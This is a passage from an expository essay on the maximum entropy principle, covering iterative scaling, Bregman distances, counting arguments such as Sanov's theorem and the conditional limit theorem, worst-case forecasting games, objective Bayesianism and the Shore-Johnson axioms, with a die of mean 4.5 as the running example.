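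Ireland and Kullback had a similar argument, but Csiszár found a gap in it. Earlier proofs needed a starting table without zeros, whereas Csiszár's requires only that some feasible table be zero wherever the starting table is. If the starting table has a zero at bottom left, for example, the procedure converges to the table with rows (0.6, 0.1) and (0, 0.3), the only feasible table with that zero. If the zero is at top left instead, the tables keep alternating without settling. No feasible table has that zero, because the whole 0.7 of the top row would have to go into a column whose total is 0.4.

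Each step is easy here because a marginal has an explicit projection formula, which a fixed mean lacks. Darroch and Ratcliff's generalised iterative scaling of 1972 gets round this, and Csiszár later derived it from the same theorem. For the die one treats face k as k/6 "high" and 1 − k/6 "low". A mean of 4.5 requires 0.75 high and 0.25 low, while a fair die has 0.583 and 0.417. One then multiplies pₖ by

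(0.75/0.583)^(k/6) × (0.25/0.417)^(1 − k/6)

After one step, each face is 1.135 times as probable as the one before it, and the multiplier is 0.127. In the solution these values are 1.449 and 0.371. Each later step reduces the remaining error in the multiplier by about a third. This is much slower than Newton's method, whose first step reached 0.343, but it converges from any member of the exponential family, whereas Newton's method can diverge.

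For convex sets that are not linear, such as those defined by inequality constraints, repeated projection still converges to a feasible distribution, but generally not to the nearest one. Dykstra's 1985 modification finds the nearest distribution by correcting each projection for the earlier ones.

With infinitely many outcomes, the proof fails at the step that takes a subsequence. D behaves like a squared length, so the sequence may not converge even if its steps shrink to zero and their D values have a finite sum. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have squares that add up to about 1.64, but their lengths add up to infinity, so the sequence could in principle keep moving without approaching a limit. Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, prove convergence under extra conditions on the scaling factors. They also allow constraints that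 fix the distribution of any function of the outcome, such as the output of a computer model. Each step multiplies the probability of a parameter value by the ratio of the required probability of its output to the current probability of that output. They used the procedure on data from the early stage of a Covid surge to estimate how the parameters of an epidemic model varied among 113 American counties with universities. They then forecast the overall trend and the variation between counties.

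### Other distances with the same geometry

The geometry is not a reason to prefer D, because several other measures of difference share it. The table below compares three of them with D for the mean of 2.3, with R = u and P = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). In every row the first distance is the sum of the other two.

| Measure | Projection of u | P to u | P to projection | Projection to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
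| D | (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) | 0.1553 | 0.0866 | 0.0687 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | (0.183, 0.333, 0.483) | 0.0867 | 0.0417 | 0.0450 |
| Bregman distance from −Σ log pᵢ | (0.204, 0.291, 0.504) | 0.6162 | 0.4062 | 0.2100 |
| Relative alpha-entropy, α = 1/2 | (0.200, 0.300, 0.500) | 0.0901 | 0.0551 | 0.0350 |

The first three are Bregman distances, which measure how far a convex function rises at P above its tangent plane at Q. The function Σ pᵢ log pᵢ gives D, and Σ pᵢ² gives the squared Euclidean distance. The projection in the third row is the distribution that minimises D(u‖p). Csiszár notes that the Pythagorean identity and the proof for repeated projection carry over to all Bregman distances, apart from some technical conditions. Csiszár and Matúš (2012) extend the theory in *Generalized minimizers of convex integral functionals, Bregman distance, Pythagorean identities*.

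The relative alpha-entropies are a different family. Kumar and Sundaresan (2014), in *Minimization Problems Based on Relative α-Entropy I*, start from the extra code length that D measures. If one penalises long codewords exponentially instead of averaging their lengths, the extra cost is

(α/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢqᵢ^(α−1) − (1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α + log Σ qᵢ^α

with α below 1, and as α approaches 1 this approaches D. Minimising it from equal probabilities maximises the Rényi entropy, log(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α). The solution follows a power law instead of an exponential. For α = 1/2, each probability in the last row of the table is one over the square of a linear function of the outcome. When α is below 1, linear constraints on finitely many outcomes give an exact Pythagorean theorem, learning constraints one at a time gives the same answer as learning them together, and repeated projection converges.

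The Rényi divergence also has a Pythagorean theorem, but for sets of a different shape. *On The Equivalence of Projections In Relative α-Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2017) shows that this theorem is equivalent to the one for relative α-entropy under the map that replaces each distribution p with p^α, rescaled. *Information from coincidences* (2026) gives the version with equality for constraints on averages under the rescaled distribution.

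Other divergences besides D also have projections that exist, are unique and vary smoothly. Geenens, Kojadinovic and Martini (2024), in *On the differentiability of ϕ-projections in the discrete finite case*, study a large class of divergences that includes D, D with its arguments reversed, and Pearson's chi-squared. For many of them, the projection onto a set defined by linear equations changes smoothly with the distribution being projected, so a small sampling error in that distribution causes only a small error in the projection.

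Some of the rivals do behave worse near the boundary. If the mean is 2.8, the nearest distribution to u in Euclidean distance is (0, 0.2, 0.8), which rules out outcome 1 although (0.1, 0, 0.9) is also feasible. The Pythagorean theorem then becomes a strict inequality: the squared distance from (0.1, 0, 0.9) to u is 0.487, while the squared distances from (0.1, 0, 0.9) to the projection and from the projection to u add up to 0.407. Csiszár gives these unforced zeros as one reason to prefer D for quantities that cannot be negative. Relative alpha-entropies with α above 1 can also produce unforced zeros, and the result can then depend on the order in which constraints are learned. In an example by Kumar and Sundaresan with α = 2, four equally probable outcomes and the constraint 8p₁ + 4p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄ = 7, the projection is (3/4, 1/4, 0, 0). If one then learns that p₂ = 1/8, starting again from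 equal probabilities gives (19/24, 1/8, 1/12, 0), but updating the first projection gives a different result. These objections don't apply to the last two rows of the table, whose projections also avoid unforced zeros.

Merging outcomes can never increase D, but it can increase a relative alpha-entropy. For example, the relative alpha-entropy with α = 1/2 between (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) and (0.3, 0.35, 0.35) is 0.070. For someone who cannot tell outcomes 2 and 3 apart, the distributions become (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7), and the alpha-entropy rises to 0.085, as though losing information had made them easier to distinguish. D is 0.116 in both cases. This is a good reason to prefer D, but it is a requirement on inference rather than a fact of geometry, and Csiszár himself turned to axioms of inference in 1991.

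## Counting the outcomes of many throws

Several measures of difference share the geometry of discrimination information, but only entropy arises from counting the possible orders of outcomes in a series of throws. Jaynes used this fact to defend his answer to the die problem.

Twenty throws of a die that average 4.5 add up to 90. Ten 4s and ten 5s give this total and can fall in 184,756 different orders. Five each of 3, 4, 5 and 6 also give it and can fall in 11.7 billion orders. One 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s can fall in 168 billion orders. These last counts are 20 times the maximum entropy probabilities for the die, rounded to whole numbers.

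In general, N throws in which face k comes up nₖ times can fall in

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!)

orders. Stirling's approximation, log N! ≈ N log N − N, turns this into

log W ≈ N log N − Σ nₖ log nₖ = −N Σ fₖ log fₖ = N H(f)

where fₖ = nₖ/N is the observed frequency of face k. So (log W)/N tends to the entropy of the frequencies. The approximation is poor for 20 throws, where (log W)/N is 1.29 for the best counts and their entropy is 1.61. For 1,000 throws the two figures are 1.598 and 1.614.

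Because N multiplies the entropy, small differences in entropy become very large differences in the number of orders. The straight-line die that Jaynes considered as an alternative has an entropy only 0.018 below the maximum, but in 1,000 throws the maximum entropy frequencies can occur in about 70 million times as many orders as the straight-line ones.

### Wallis's version

In *Probability Theory* (2003), Jaynes reports a version of the argument that Graham Wallis suggested to him in 1962 and that does not involve throwing a die. Someone who has to assign probabilities to six faces divides the total probability into n equal portions and tosses them blindly into six boxes of equal size, one for each face. If box k receives nₖ portions, face k is assigned the probability nₖ/n. If the resulting mean is not 4.5, the person empties the boxes and starts again. The assignment most likely to be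 accepted is the one with the greatest W among those with a mean of 4.5. With 20 portions it is (0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35), and as n increases it approaches the maximum entropy distribution.

Jaynes liked this version because it doesn't mention information or uncertainty, and because it applies to events that happen only once. But it is hard to see why anyone should choose their beliefs by a lottery, and the lottery already has equal probabilities built in, because the boxes are the same size. If box k has a share qₖ of the total width, the most probable assignment minimises D(p‖q) instead of maximising entropy.

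### How tightly the sequences concentrate

Jaynes (1979), in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, calculated how closely the sequences cluster around the maximum. By the Pythagorean identity, the gap between the greatest entropy and the entropy of frequencies f is D(f‖p*), where p* is the maximum entropy distribution. For f near p*, this is about half of Σ (fₖ − p*ₖ)²/p*ₖ. The number of sequences with frequencies f therefore falls off around p* approximately as a Gaussian, in as many dimensions as the constraints leave free. This leads to the theorem that, among all sequences that satisfy m constraints on n outcomes, 2N times the entropy gap has approximately a chi-squared distribution with n − m − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of that many squared independent standard normal variables.

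For the die this makes 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and the fraction of sequences whose entropy is more than g below the maximum is about

(1 + Ng) exp(−Ng)

With N = 1,000, this fraction is 5 per cent at g = 0.0047. So 95 per cent of the sequences that average 4.5 have an entropy between about 1.609 and 1.614, and 95 per cent have a frequency of sixes between 0.327 and 0.368. About two sequences in ten million have an entropy as low as the straight line's. With only 100 throws, the entropies are much less concentrated. The 95 per cent range starts at 1.566, and about 45 per cent of the sequences have less entropy than the straight line.

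Jaynes came to the theorem by studying 20,000 throws of a die that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf had recorded in the nineteenth century. He noticed that N times the entropy gap was half the usual chi-squared statistic. Wolf's throws averaged 3.598. For a typical sequence with that average, 2N times the entropy gap would probably be below 9.5, but for Wolf's it was 204, mainly because threes and fours were too rare. Jaynes attributed this to the die being slightly longer between its 3 and 4 faces. Adding the combined observed frequency of threes and fours as a second constraint reduces the figure to 9.4, still above the 95 per cent limit of 7.8 for the remaining three degrees of freedom.

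Jaynes saw such failures as a strength of the method because they reveal that a constraint is missing. They also show that a real die may not produce a sequence with a given property even if most sequences have it. Someone who knew only Wolf's average would have confidently predicted the wrong frequencies.

### Sanov's theorem

Counting becomes probability once one says how the die behaves. If face k has probability qₖ, any particular sequence with frequencies f has probability exp(N Σ fₖ log qₖ). Multiplying by the number of orders, about exp(N H(f)), gives the probability of seeing the frequencies f in any order:

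P(f) ≈ exp(−N D(f‖q))

The reference distribution q therefore has a physical meaning, as the distribution that generates the throws. For a fair die, q is the uniform distribution u, so ranking frequencies by probability is the same as ranking them by entropy.

The number of possible lists of frequencies is at most (N + 1)⁶, which grows far more slowly than the exponentials shrink. The probability that f lands in some set A therefore depends, to a first approximation, only on the member of A nearest to q. Sanov's theorem of 1957 makes this exact: for any set A that is the closure of its interior,

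(1/N) log P(f in A) → −min D(p‖q), with the minimum over p in A

Let A be the set of distributions with a mean of at least 4.5. The maximum entropy distribution in A is the nearest to a fair die, with a discrimination information of 0.178, so the chance that N throws of a fair die average at least 4.5 falls roughly as exp(−0.178N). The theorem gives only the rate of decrease, not the probability itself. For 20 throws the formula gives 0.028, about five times too high, and for 100 throws it gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about twelve times too high.

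### The conditional limit theorem

Suppose that a fair die has, improbably, averaged exactly 4.5. We can find the probability of each value of the first throw by counting the possible sequences. Two throws must total 9, and the possible sequences are (3, 6), (6, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4), so the first throw is equally likely to be a 3, 4, 5 or 6. Four throws can total 18 in 80 ways, of which 25 begin with a six and three with a one. The same count for ten throws gives the third row below.

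| Throws averaging 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Limit | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The limit is the maximum entropy distribution. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, prove this in two steps.

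First, suppose that the die is loaded and its expected value really is 4.5. The chance that the first throw shows j, given the total, is the ordinary chance of j multiplied by

P(the other N − 1 throws total 4.5N − j) / P(all N throws total 4.5N)

Near the expected total, neighbouring totals are almost equally probable when N is large. The ratio tends to 1 for every j, so learning the average makes no difference in the limit.

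The second step loads the fair die by multiplying the probability of each face k by c exp(λk), with λ = 0.371 and c chosen to keep the total at one. This multiplies the probability of every sequence that totals 4.5N by the same factor, cᴺ exp(4.5Nλ), so the relative probabilities of these sequences don't change. Given an average of 4.5, the fair die and the loaded die therefore produce each sequence with the same probability. By the first step, the throws then follow the loaded die's probabilities, which are the maximum entropy ones.

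The second step does not require a fair die. If the throws come from q, the limit is qₖ exp(λk)/Z, the distribution with the required mean that minimises D(p‖q). Csiszár's 1984 paper covers more general convex constraints and shows that any fixed number of throws become nearly independent, each with the I-projection as its distribution.

The theorem has exceptions. Van Campenhout and Cover consider a variable whose values are 0, π and 5. Since π is irrational, the average of any number of results can be exactly π only if every result is π, so conditioning on that average makes every result certain to be π. Conditioning on a narrow interval around π avoids the problem. Another exception occurs when large values are too common for any multiplier to give the required average, as with probabilities proportional to 1/k³. A single very large result can then account for the whole excess in the average,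 while the other results keep their original distribution.

The theorem applies naturally to a gas, where an enormous number of particles share a fixed total energy and the question concerns one of them. Van Campenhout and Cover take particles whose velocities are uniformly distributed over a cube and fix their average squared speed. The distribution of one particle's velocity then approaches a normal distribution cut off at the sides of the cube, which is the Maxwell–Boltzmann law for a gas.

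### The next throw

Jaynes asked for the probabilities on the next toss of the die, whereas the conditional limit theorem describes a toss that is already part of the average. The difference matters because the theorem assumes that the die is known to be fair, or equivalently that all sequences were equally likely beforehand. Someone certain of that must conclude, after 1,000 throws averaging 4.5, that an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹ has occurred. They must still give a six a probability of 1/6 on the next throw, because past throws carry no information about future ones if all sequences are equally likely. A reader's comment under the essay *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* raises the same difficulty. Grünwald (2008), whose theorems cover both concentration and conditioning for any reference distribution, calls concentration a characterization of the maximum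 entropy rule and notes that some would call it a justification.

The same distinction matters in the dispute over setting the expected value equal to a sample average, the step that Shalizi rejects. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that Jaynes's defence of this step is unsatisfactory, and that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. For example, suppose 20 throws averaged 4.5 and the constraint is only that the expected value lie within 0.75 of that average, about two standard errors. The maximum entropy distribution then has a mean of 3.75 and gives a six a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.35 when the expected value is set to 4.5.

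Jaynes's concentration argument provides a reply because it concerns the frequencies in the same N throws that produced the average. For those throws, equating the expected value with the observed average is exactly right, even when N is 2. The argument treats all the throws alike, so given their average, each has the same expected value, which must be 4.5. Every row of the table above has this mean. The reply doesn't extend to the next throw, for which the average of past throws is only an estimate of the expected value.

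Cheeseman and Stutz, in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, keep the maximum entropy rule but treat the expected value as uncertain. They find the maximum entropy distribution for each possible expected value, which yields a range of probabilities for each face. For 20 throws averaging 4.5, the standard error of the average is about 0.34, and the probability of a six becomes 0.35 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. For 1,000 throws the standard deviation is about 0.01. This accounts for sampling error in the mean, but it still assumes that the maximum entropy distribution would be right if the mean were known exactly. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, entirely separate observations from knowledge of an expected value. Observations enter through the likelihood, as in any Bayesian calculation, while knowledge of an expected value restricts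 the prior.

### A prior spread over all dice

A Bayesian who doesn't know how the die is loaded can start from a prior over all possible dice. The simplest choice treats every set of six probabilities as equally plausible. Under this prior, every list of counts (n₁, …, n₆) with the same N has the same probability, however many orders of throws produce it. Ten fours and ten fives are as probable as the list with 168 billion orders. The multiplicities used in the counting argument no longer make some lists more probable than others, because the prior gives as much weight to dice that nearly always show fours and fives as to dice that are nearly fair.

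Suppose this Bayesian learns that a very large number of throws averaged 4.5. The posterior is then spread evenly over the whole feasible set, and the probabilities for the next throw are the average of the distributions in it:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Uniform prior over dice | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.342 |

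The two rows are surprisingly close, and for a bet on one throw it would hardly matter which one was used, but they imply very different things about the long run. Under the uniform prior, the probability of a six has a standard deviation of 0.145, and learning only the average of further throws doesn't reduce it. The counting argument, applied to 1,000 throws, gives the frequency of sixes a standard deviation of 0.010. A Bayesian with the uniform prior would therefore think it a mistake to rely on the concentration theorem and offer long odds against a frequency below 0.3, and Wolf's die suggests that this objection has some merit.

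Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, shows that the classical rule approximates a particular Bayesian model in which the order of the throws is irrelevant. Its prior weights each die p by roughly exp(L H(p)), which is about the number of orders in which L imaginary throws could produce the frequencies p. L = 0 gives the uniform prior. When L is large, and the number of real throws is much larger still, the posterior concentrates around the maximum entropy distribution. With L = 100, the probability of a six is 0.35 with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

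A large L expresses a strong prior belief that the die is close to fair, and an average of 4.5 is strong evidence against that belief. The prior with L = 100 makes a true mean of 4.5 several million times less probable than the uniform prior does. A Bayesian who was unsure which of the two priors to use would practically discard the one that leads to Jaynes's answer after learning the average.

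## A forecaster who must guard against the worst case

Each of the counting arguments needs an assumption about where the die came from, such as a prior that favours nearly fair dice. Another defence of the maximum entropy rule uses a game and assumes only the constraints. A forecaster announces a distribution q, an opponent called nature picks any distribution p that satisfies the constraints, and the die lands according to p. If it shows x, the forecaster incurs the logarithmic loss −log q(x), which is 0 if q gave x probability 1, 0.69 if q gave it probability one half, and infinite if q gave it probability 0. The forecaster wants to choose q to minimise the largest expected loss that nature can cause.

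Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described the game in terms of codes. An observer chooses codewords for the outcomes, nature chooses a distribution consistent with what the observer knows, and the observer's loss is the average codeword length. This is the same game because an efficient code for q gives x a codeword of length about −log q(x). Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended the game to other losses.

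### The same loss against every feasible die

For the die with a mean of 4.5, the maximum entropy forecast p* gives face k the probability exp(0.371k)/Z, with log Z = 3.283. If the die shows k, the forecaster therefore loses 3.283 − 0.371k. Each extra spot lowers the loss by the same amount, so the expected loss depends only on the mean:

log Z − 4.5λ = 1.614 = H(p*)

This holds for any linear constraints because, as in Lewis's problem, log p* has the same average under every feasible p.

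Every forecast other than p* has a larger worst-case expected loss. The expected loss of q against p is H(p) + D(p‖q), so if the true distribution is p*, the loss is H(p*) + D(p*‖q), which exceeds H(p*) unless q is p*. The table gives the expected losses of three forecasts against four feasible dice.

| Forecast | Maximum entropy die | Fair over 3 to 6 | Fours and fives only | 30% ones, 70% sixes |
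|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| Straight line | 1.635 | 1.541 | 1.505 | 1.942 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |

The straight line has a lower loss against some dice, but its worst-case loss is much higher. Equal probabilities also have a constant loss, and Topsøe notes that every member of the exponential family does too. For multiplier λ, that loss is F(λ), the dual function. Minimising the dual function therefore means choosing the constant-loss forecast with the lowest loss.

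If nature had to move first and show p to the forecaster, the forecaster would announce p and lose H(p), so nature would pick the die with the greatest entropy. The loss would again be 1.614, so moving first does not increase the forecaster's loss. Grünwald and Dawid stress that the forecaster may announce any distribution, feasible or not, so the feasibility of the best forecast is derived rather than assumed. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) consider the equilibrium of this game a more basic principle than maximum entropy.

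With an inequality constraint, p* guarantees only an upper limit on expected loss. If the mean is at least 4.5, that limit is 1.614, and the loss is only 1.057 if the die always shows a six. It matters more that the feasible set is convex. If the forecaster knows only that the die always shows the same face, the set is not convex. All six feasible distributions have zero entropy, and announcing any of them risks an infinite loss. The best forecast gives each face equal probability, but that distribution is not feasible.

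Suppose a bookmaker pays six times the stake on the winning face, and a gambler divides all their wealth among the faces in the proportions q. A throw of k multiplies the wealth by 6qₖ, so the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by log 6 minus the expected loss. With p*, this average growth is D(p*‖u) = 0.178 per throw against every feasible die, so the wealth grows by about 19.5 per cent per throw in the long run. With the straight line, the gambler loses about 14 per cent per throw against the die that shows only ones and sixes. If the bookmaker instead pays 1/rₖ times the stake on face k, r replaces u as the reference distribution, and the stakes with the best worst-case growth are the feasible distribution nearest to r. Topsøe proves this in a second game, which scores the observer by the improvement over a fixed code.

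Topsøe's theorem also covers some cases in which no nearest distribution exists. In the earlier example with probabilities proportional to 1/k³ and a required mean of 2, the gambler should stake the reference R, though this doesn't guarantee any growth. Any other stakes lose money in the long run against some feasible distribution.

### Other losses select other distributions

Logarithmic loss suits coding and this kind of gambling, but many forecasters face other penalties. A common one is squared error, also called the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others:

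1 − 2q(x) + Σ qₖ²

The forecast q(x) itself must now be a linear function of x for the expected loss to depend only on the mean. For the die, that gives Jaynes's straight line. Its expected squared error is 0.776 against every feasible die, while that of p* rises to a maximum of 0.823 when the die shows only fours and fives. The second half of the proof also carries over, because the expected squared error of q against p is 1 − Σ pₖ² plus the squared distance between p and q.

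Grünwald and Dawid cover both cases with one theorem. They define the entropy of p for a given loss as the smallest expected loss of someone who knows p. Under broad conditions, the distribution with the greatest entropy of this kind leads to the best worst-case decision. For squared error, the entropy is 1 − Σ pₖ², so the worst-case argument supports Miller and Goodman's shorter-vector rule, with negative probabilities excluded. When that exclusion changes the forecast, the expected loss is no longer the same for every distribution that satisfies the constraints. For example, if the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 and their mean is 2.8, the best forecast is (0, 0.2, 0.8). Its expected loss is 0.32 if it is correct and 0.24 if the true distribution is (0.1, 0, 0.9).

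The simplest decision is a single guess, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong. In the three-outcome example with a mean of 2.3, maximum entropy gives outcome 3 a probability of 0.495, so someone who trusted that figure would always guess 3. Nature can hold this guesser to a success rate of 30 per cent. Guessing 3 two times in three and 2 otherwise succeeds with probability

(p₂ + 2p₃)/3 = (mean − 1)/3 = 0.433

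whichever feasible distribution nature picks. Choosing p* and then deciding as if it were true therefore does not protect against the worst case in general.

### Regret instead of loss

Part of the logarithmic loss is unavoidable, since even someone who knew p would lose H(p). The rest, D(p‖q), comes from not knowing p, and decision theorists call it regret. Grünwald and Dawid think regret is often the more natural thing to guard against in statistical problems. Perez's barycentre principle minimizes the greatest regret over the feasible set.

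For a linear constraint, the regret of p* is H(p*) − H(p), so it is greatest where p has the least entropy. In the three-outcome example, the regret is 0.419 at one end of the feasible segment, (0, 0.7, 0.3), and 0.383 at the other, (0.35, 0, 0.65). Since D(p‖q) is convex in p, the greatest regret for any forecast q is at one of the two ends. Moving q from p* a little towards the first end lowers the larger regret and raises the smaller one until both are about 0.399. The resulting forecast, the barycentre, is (0.190, 0.321, 0.490), compared with (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) for maximum entropy. It has a lower greatest regret than maximum entropy, but its greatest expected loss is slightly higher, at 1.047 against 1.030.

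The barycentre is the average of the two ends with weights 0.46 and 0.54. It is therefore also the forecast of a Bayesian who is sure that the truth is one of these two distributions and gives them those weights as prior probabilities.

The rules can differ more, as in an example from Perez and Studený where one variable is 0 with probability 1/3, another is 0 with probability 1/4, and nothing else is known. Maximum entropy treats the variables as independent and gives a probability of 1/12, or 0.083, that both are 0. Its greatest regret is 0.375. The barycentre raises that probability to about 0.128 and cuts the greatest regret to 0.228. But it makes the variables dependent, although each constraint involves only one of them. This counts against the regret rule for anyone who thinks separate facts about two variables give no reason to connect them.

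### A policy or a belief

The guaranteed average loss of 1.614 holds even if p* is far from the truth. Suppose that the die shows only fours and fives. A forecaster who announces p* still loses 1.614 per throw on average, although p* gives probability 0.347 to a six, which never occurs. A forecaster who knew the die's true probabilities would lose 0.693. Because the average loss under p* is the same for every feasible die, the forecaster cannot tell from it that the forecast is wrong. The argument therefore gives a forecaster who faces this penalty and fears the worst a good reason to announce p*, but not to expect sixes about a third of the time.

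Moreover, the die is not chosen to make the forecaster lose. A forecaster with a prior over dice does best on average by announcing the average die under that prior. For the uniform prior, this improves on p* by only about 0.002 per throw, so the cautious forecast is nearly as good in this case. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether caution is rational. They remark that worst-case rules have problems, and that the known conflicts between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating carry over to their general theory.

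Objective Bayesians hold that evidence largely determines how strongly one should believe things, and some of them justify degrees of belief by appeal to the worst case. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Landes and Williamson (2013) try to derive three requirements together from this idea. Degrees of belief should be probabilities, fit what one knows about physical probabilities, and otherwise be no more extreme than the evidence demands.

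They first argue that logarithmic loss is the right default for someone who does not know what losses their beliefs will bring. They assume that fully believing a truth costs nothing, that believing it less costs more, and that the cost depends only on one's belief in that truth. Their last condition is that the costs of unrelated truths add up. If f(x) is the cost of believing a truth to degree x, and someone believes two unrelated truths to degrees x and y, their belief in both together is xy, so

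f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

Only positive multiples of −log x satisfy this and the other conditions. The last condition is needed because (1 − x)² satisfies all the others. The condition that the loss depends only on the probability given to the true outcome excludes the Brier score, which also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. Someone who cares about that spread has no reason to accept the condition.

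Next, Landes and Williamson score a person's belief in every proposition, without assuming that these beliefs add up like probabilities. The beliefs with the smallest worst-case expected loss are probabilities that fit the evidence and maximise a generalised entropy, or the limit of such probabilities if the feasible set does not contain its own boundary. This result depends on rescaling beliefs so that they never add up to more than one over any list of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case. They call the choice of scale a convention, but without the rescaling, someone could avoid all logarithmic loss by fully believing every proposition, including contradictory ones.

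The generalised entropy also depends on the weight given to each such list. One of Landes and Williamson's examples has two propositions, and the probability that both are true plus twice the probability that only the first is true equals 0.1. Maximising ordinary entropy gives a probability of 0.075 that both are true. Weighting all the lists equally gives 0.086, and scoring each proposition only against its negation gives 0.095. Landes and Williamson prefer ordinary entropy because its answers do not change when one adds an unrelated proposition to the language. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no other suitable weighting has this property.

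They accept that someone who knows the true loss should arguably guard against that loss instead. A forecaster scored by squared error would then adopt the straight-line distribution for the die. But a degree of belief that changes with the penalty looks more like a policy than a belief. To avoid this, they suggest reading the four conditions as describing how inaccurate a belief is, whatever is at stake. Logarithmic loss would then be the correct measure, not just a default. Even so, one has to explain why a believer should limit the greatest expected inaccuracy and not the greatest excess over the best possible belief, since limiting the excess leads to the barycentre.

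Objective Bayesians also disagree about which distribution to believe. *Invariant Equivocation* compares Williamson's choice, the maximum entropy distribution, with Masterton's proposal, which amounts to taking the centre of mass of the feasible set. In the three-outcome example, the centre of mass is the midpoint of the segment, (0.175, 0.35, 0.475). For the die, it is the average that the uniform prior produced.

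Other philosophers think that a person with incomplete evidence should not have a single distribution as their belief. On one version, their belief is the whole feasible set, and they pick one member only when they have to act. Landes and Williamson point out that their own argument works equally well for choosing that member. Someone could therefore believe only that the die has a mean of 4.5, which leaves the probability of a six anywhere between 0 and 0.7, and still use 0.347 as that probability when dividing their stakes.

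## Axioms that single out one rule

The worst-case argument leads to maximum entropy only if one accepts logarithmic loss. An older defence, which involves no penalty, is that one should add as little information as possible to what one knows, and the maximum entropy distribution contains the least. Hunter (2013), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, warns that this argument may use "information" in two senses. It is persuasive if the word has its ordinary meaning, but the rule minimises a formula, and calling that formula "information" does not show that it measures information in the ordinary sense. Hunter quotes the information theorist Richard Hamming, who pointed out that, by this formula, the most informative book of a given size is one full of random letters.

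Hunter defends the argument by saying that a random book is highly informative about which letters it contains and uninformative about the world, so Hamming's example confuses two subjects while using "information" in the same sense for both. Hunter adds that the information in two unrelated events should add up, so an event of probability x should carry information −log x, for the same reason that led Landes and Williamson to logarithmic loss. Averaging this over the outcomes gives entropy. But Csiszár (2008) recounts in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* that Alfréd Rényi found other kinds of average that also make information add up for independent systems. They lead to the Rényi entropies, log(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α), with Shannon's as the case α = 1. Someone who maximised any of these could also claim to be adding the least information.

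Shore and Johnson asked how a method of incorporating new facts should behave, whatever quantity it minimises.

### Four conditions on a method

Shore and Johnson consider methods that start from a reference distribution and some linear constraints, minimise some function, and return a feasible distribution. They leave the function open. Their guiding principle is that if one can solve a problem in more than one way, the answers should agree, and they turn it into four axioms:

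- Uniqueness: the same problem always has one answer.
- Invariance: the answer does not depend on the coordinates. Someone who describes cubes by edge length and someone who describes them by volume must reach the same conclusions, so long as both convert the reference distribution as well.
- System independence: given separate facts about two separate systems, it makes no difference whether one treats the systems one at a time or together.
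- Subset independence: given facts about the proportions within one group of outcomes, it makes no difference whether one treats the group by itself or along with all the other outcomes.

Subset independence does the most to simplify the unknown function. Suppose we know the probability that a die shows an even face, some facts about the proportions among the even faces, and others about the proportions among the odd ones. Facts about the odd faces must not affect the proportions among 2, 4 and 6, so the trade-off between these three cannot involve the probabilities of 1, 3 and 5. A sum with one term per outcome, Σ f(pᵢ, qᵢ), has this property. Shore and Johnson prove that, given uniqueness and invariance under relabelling, every function that satisfies subset independence gives the same answers as some sum of this kind.

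Invariance then restricts f. For a continuous quantity, p and q are densities, and changing from edge length to volume multiplies both by the same factor, which varies from point to point. Lagrange's equation must hold before and after the change, so the derivative of f with respect to p can depend only on the ratio p/q. This leaves a sum, or integral, of p h(p/q) for some function h.

This step fails for a finite list of outcomes, because there is nothing to stretch. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and Correction to "Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy"*, acknowledged that their axioms do not lead to minimum discrimination information in the discrete case. A rule that ignored the reference distribution and always maximised entropy would satisfy all four axioms. Johnson and Shore repaired the proof by adding an axiom that the method must return the reference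 distribution unchanged if it already satisfies the new constraints. The gap does not affect the maximum entropy rule itself, which does not use a reference distribution.

System independence supplies the logarithm. Start from equal probabilities, so that f depends on p alone, and let u be its derivative. One system has probabilities pᵢ and a constraint on the average of aᵢ, and the other has probabilities rₖ and a constraint on the average of bₖ. If the joint answer is the product pᵢrₖ, Lagrange's equation for the joint problem is

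u(pᵢrₖ) = μ + λaᵢ + νbₖ

Subtracting the equations for two outcomes i and j of the first system gives

u(pᵢrₖ) − u(pⱼrₖ) = λ(aᵢ − aⱼ)

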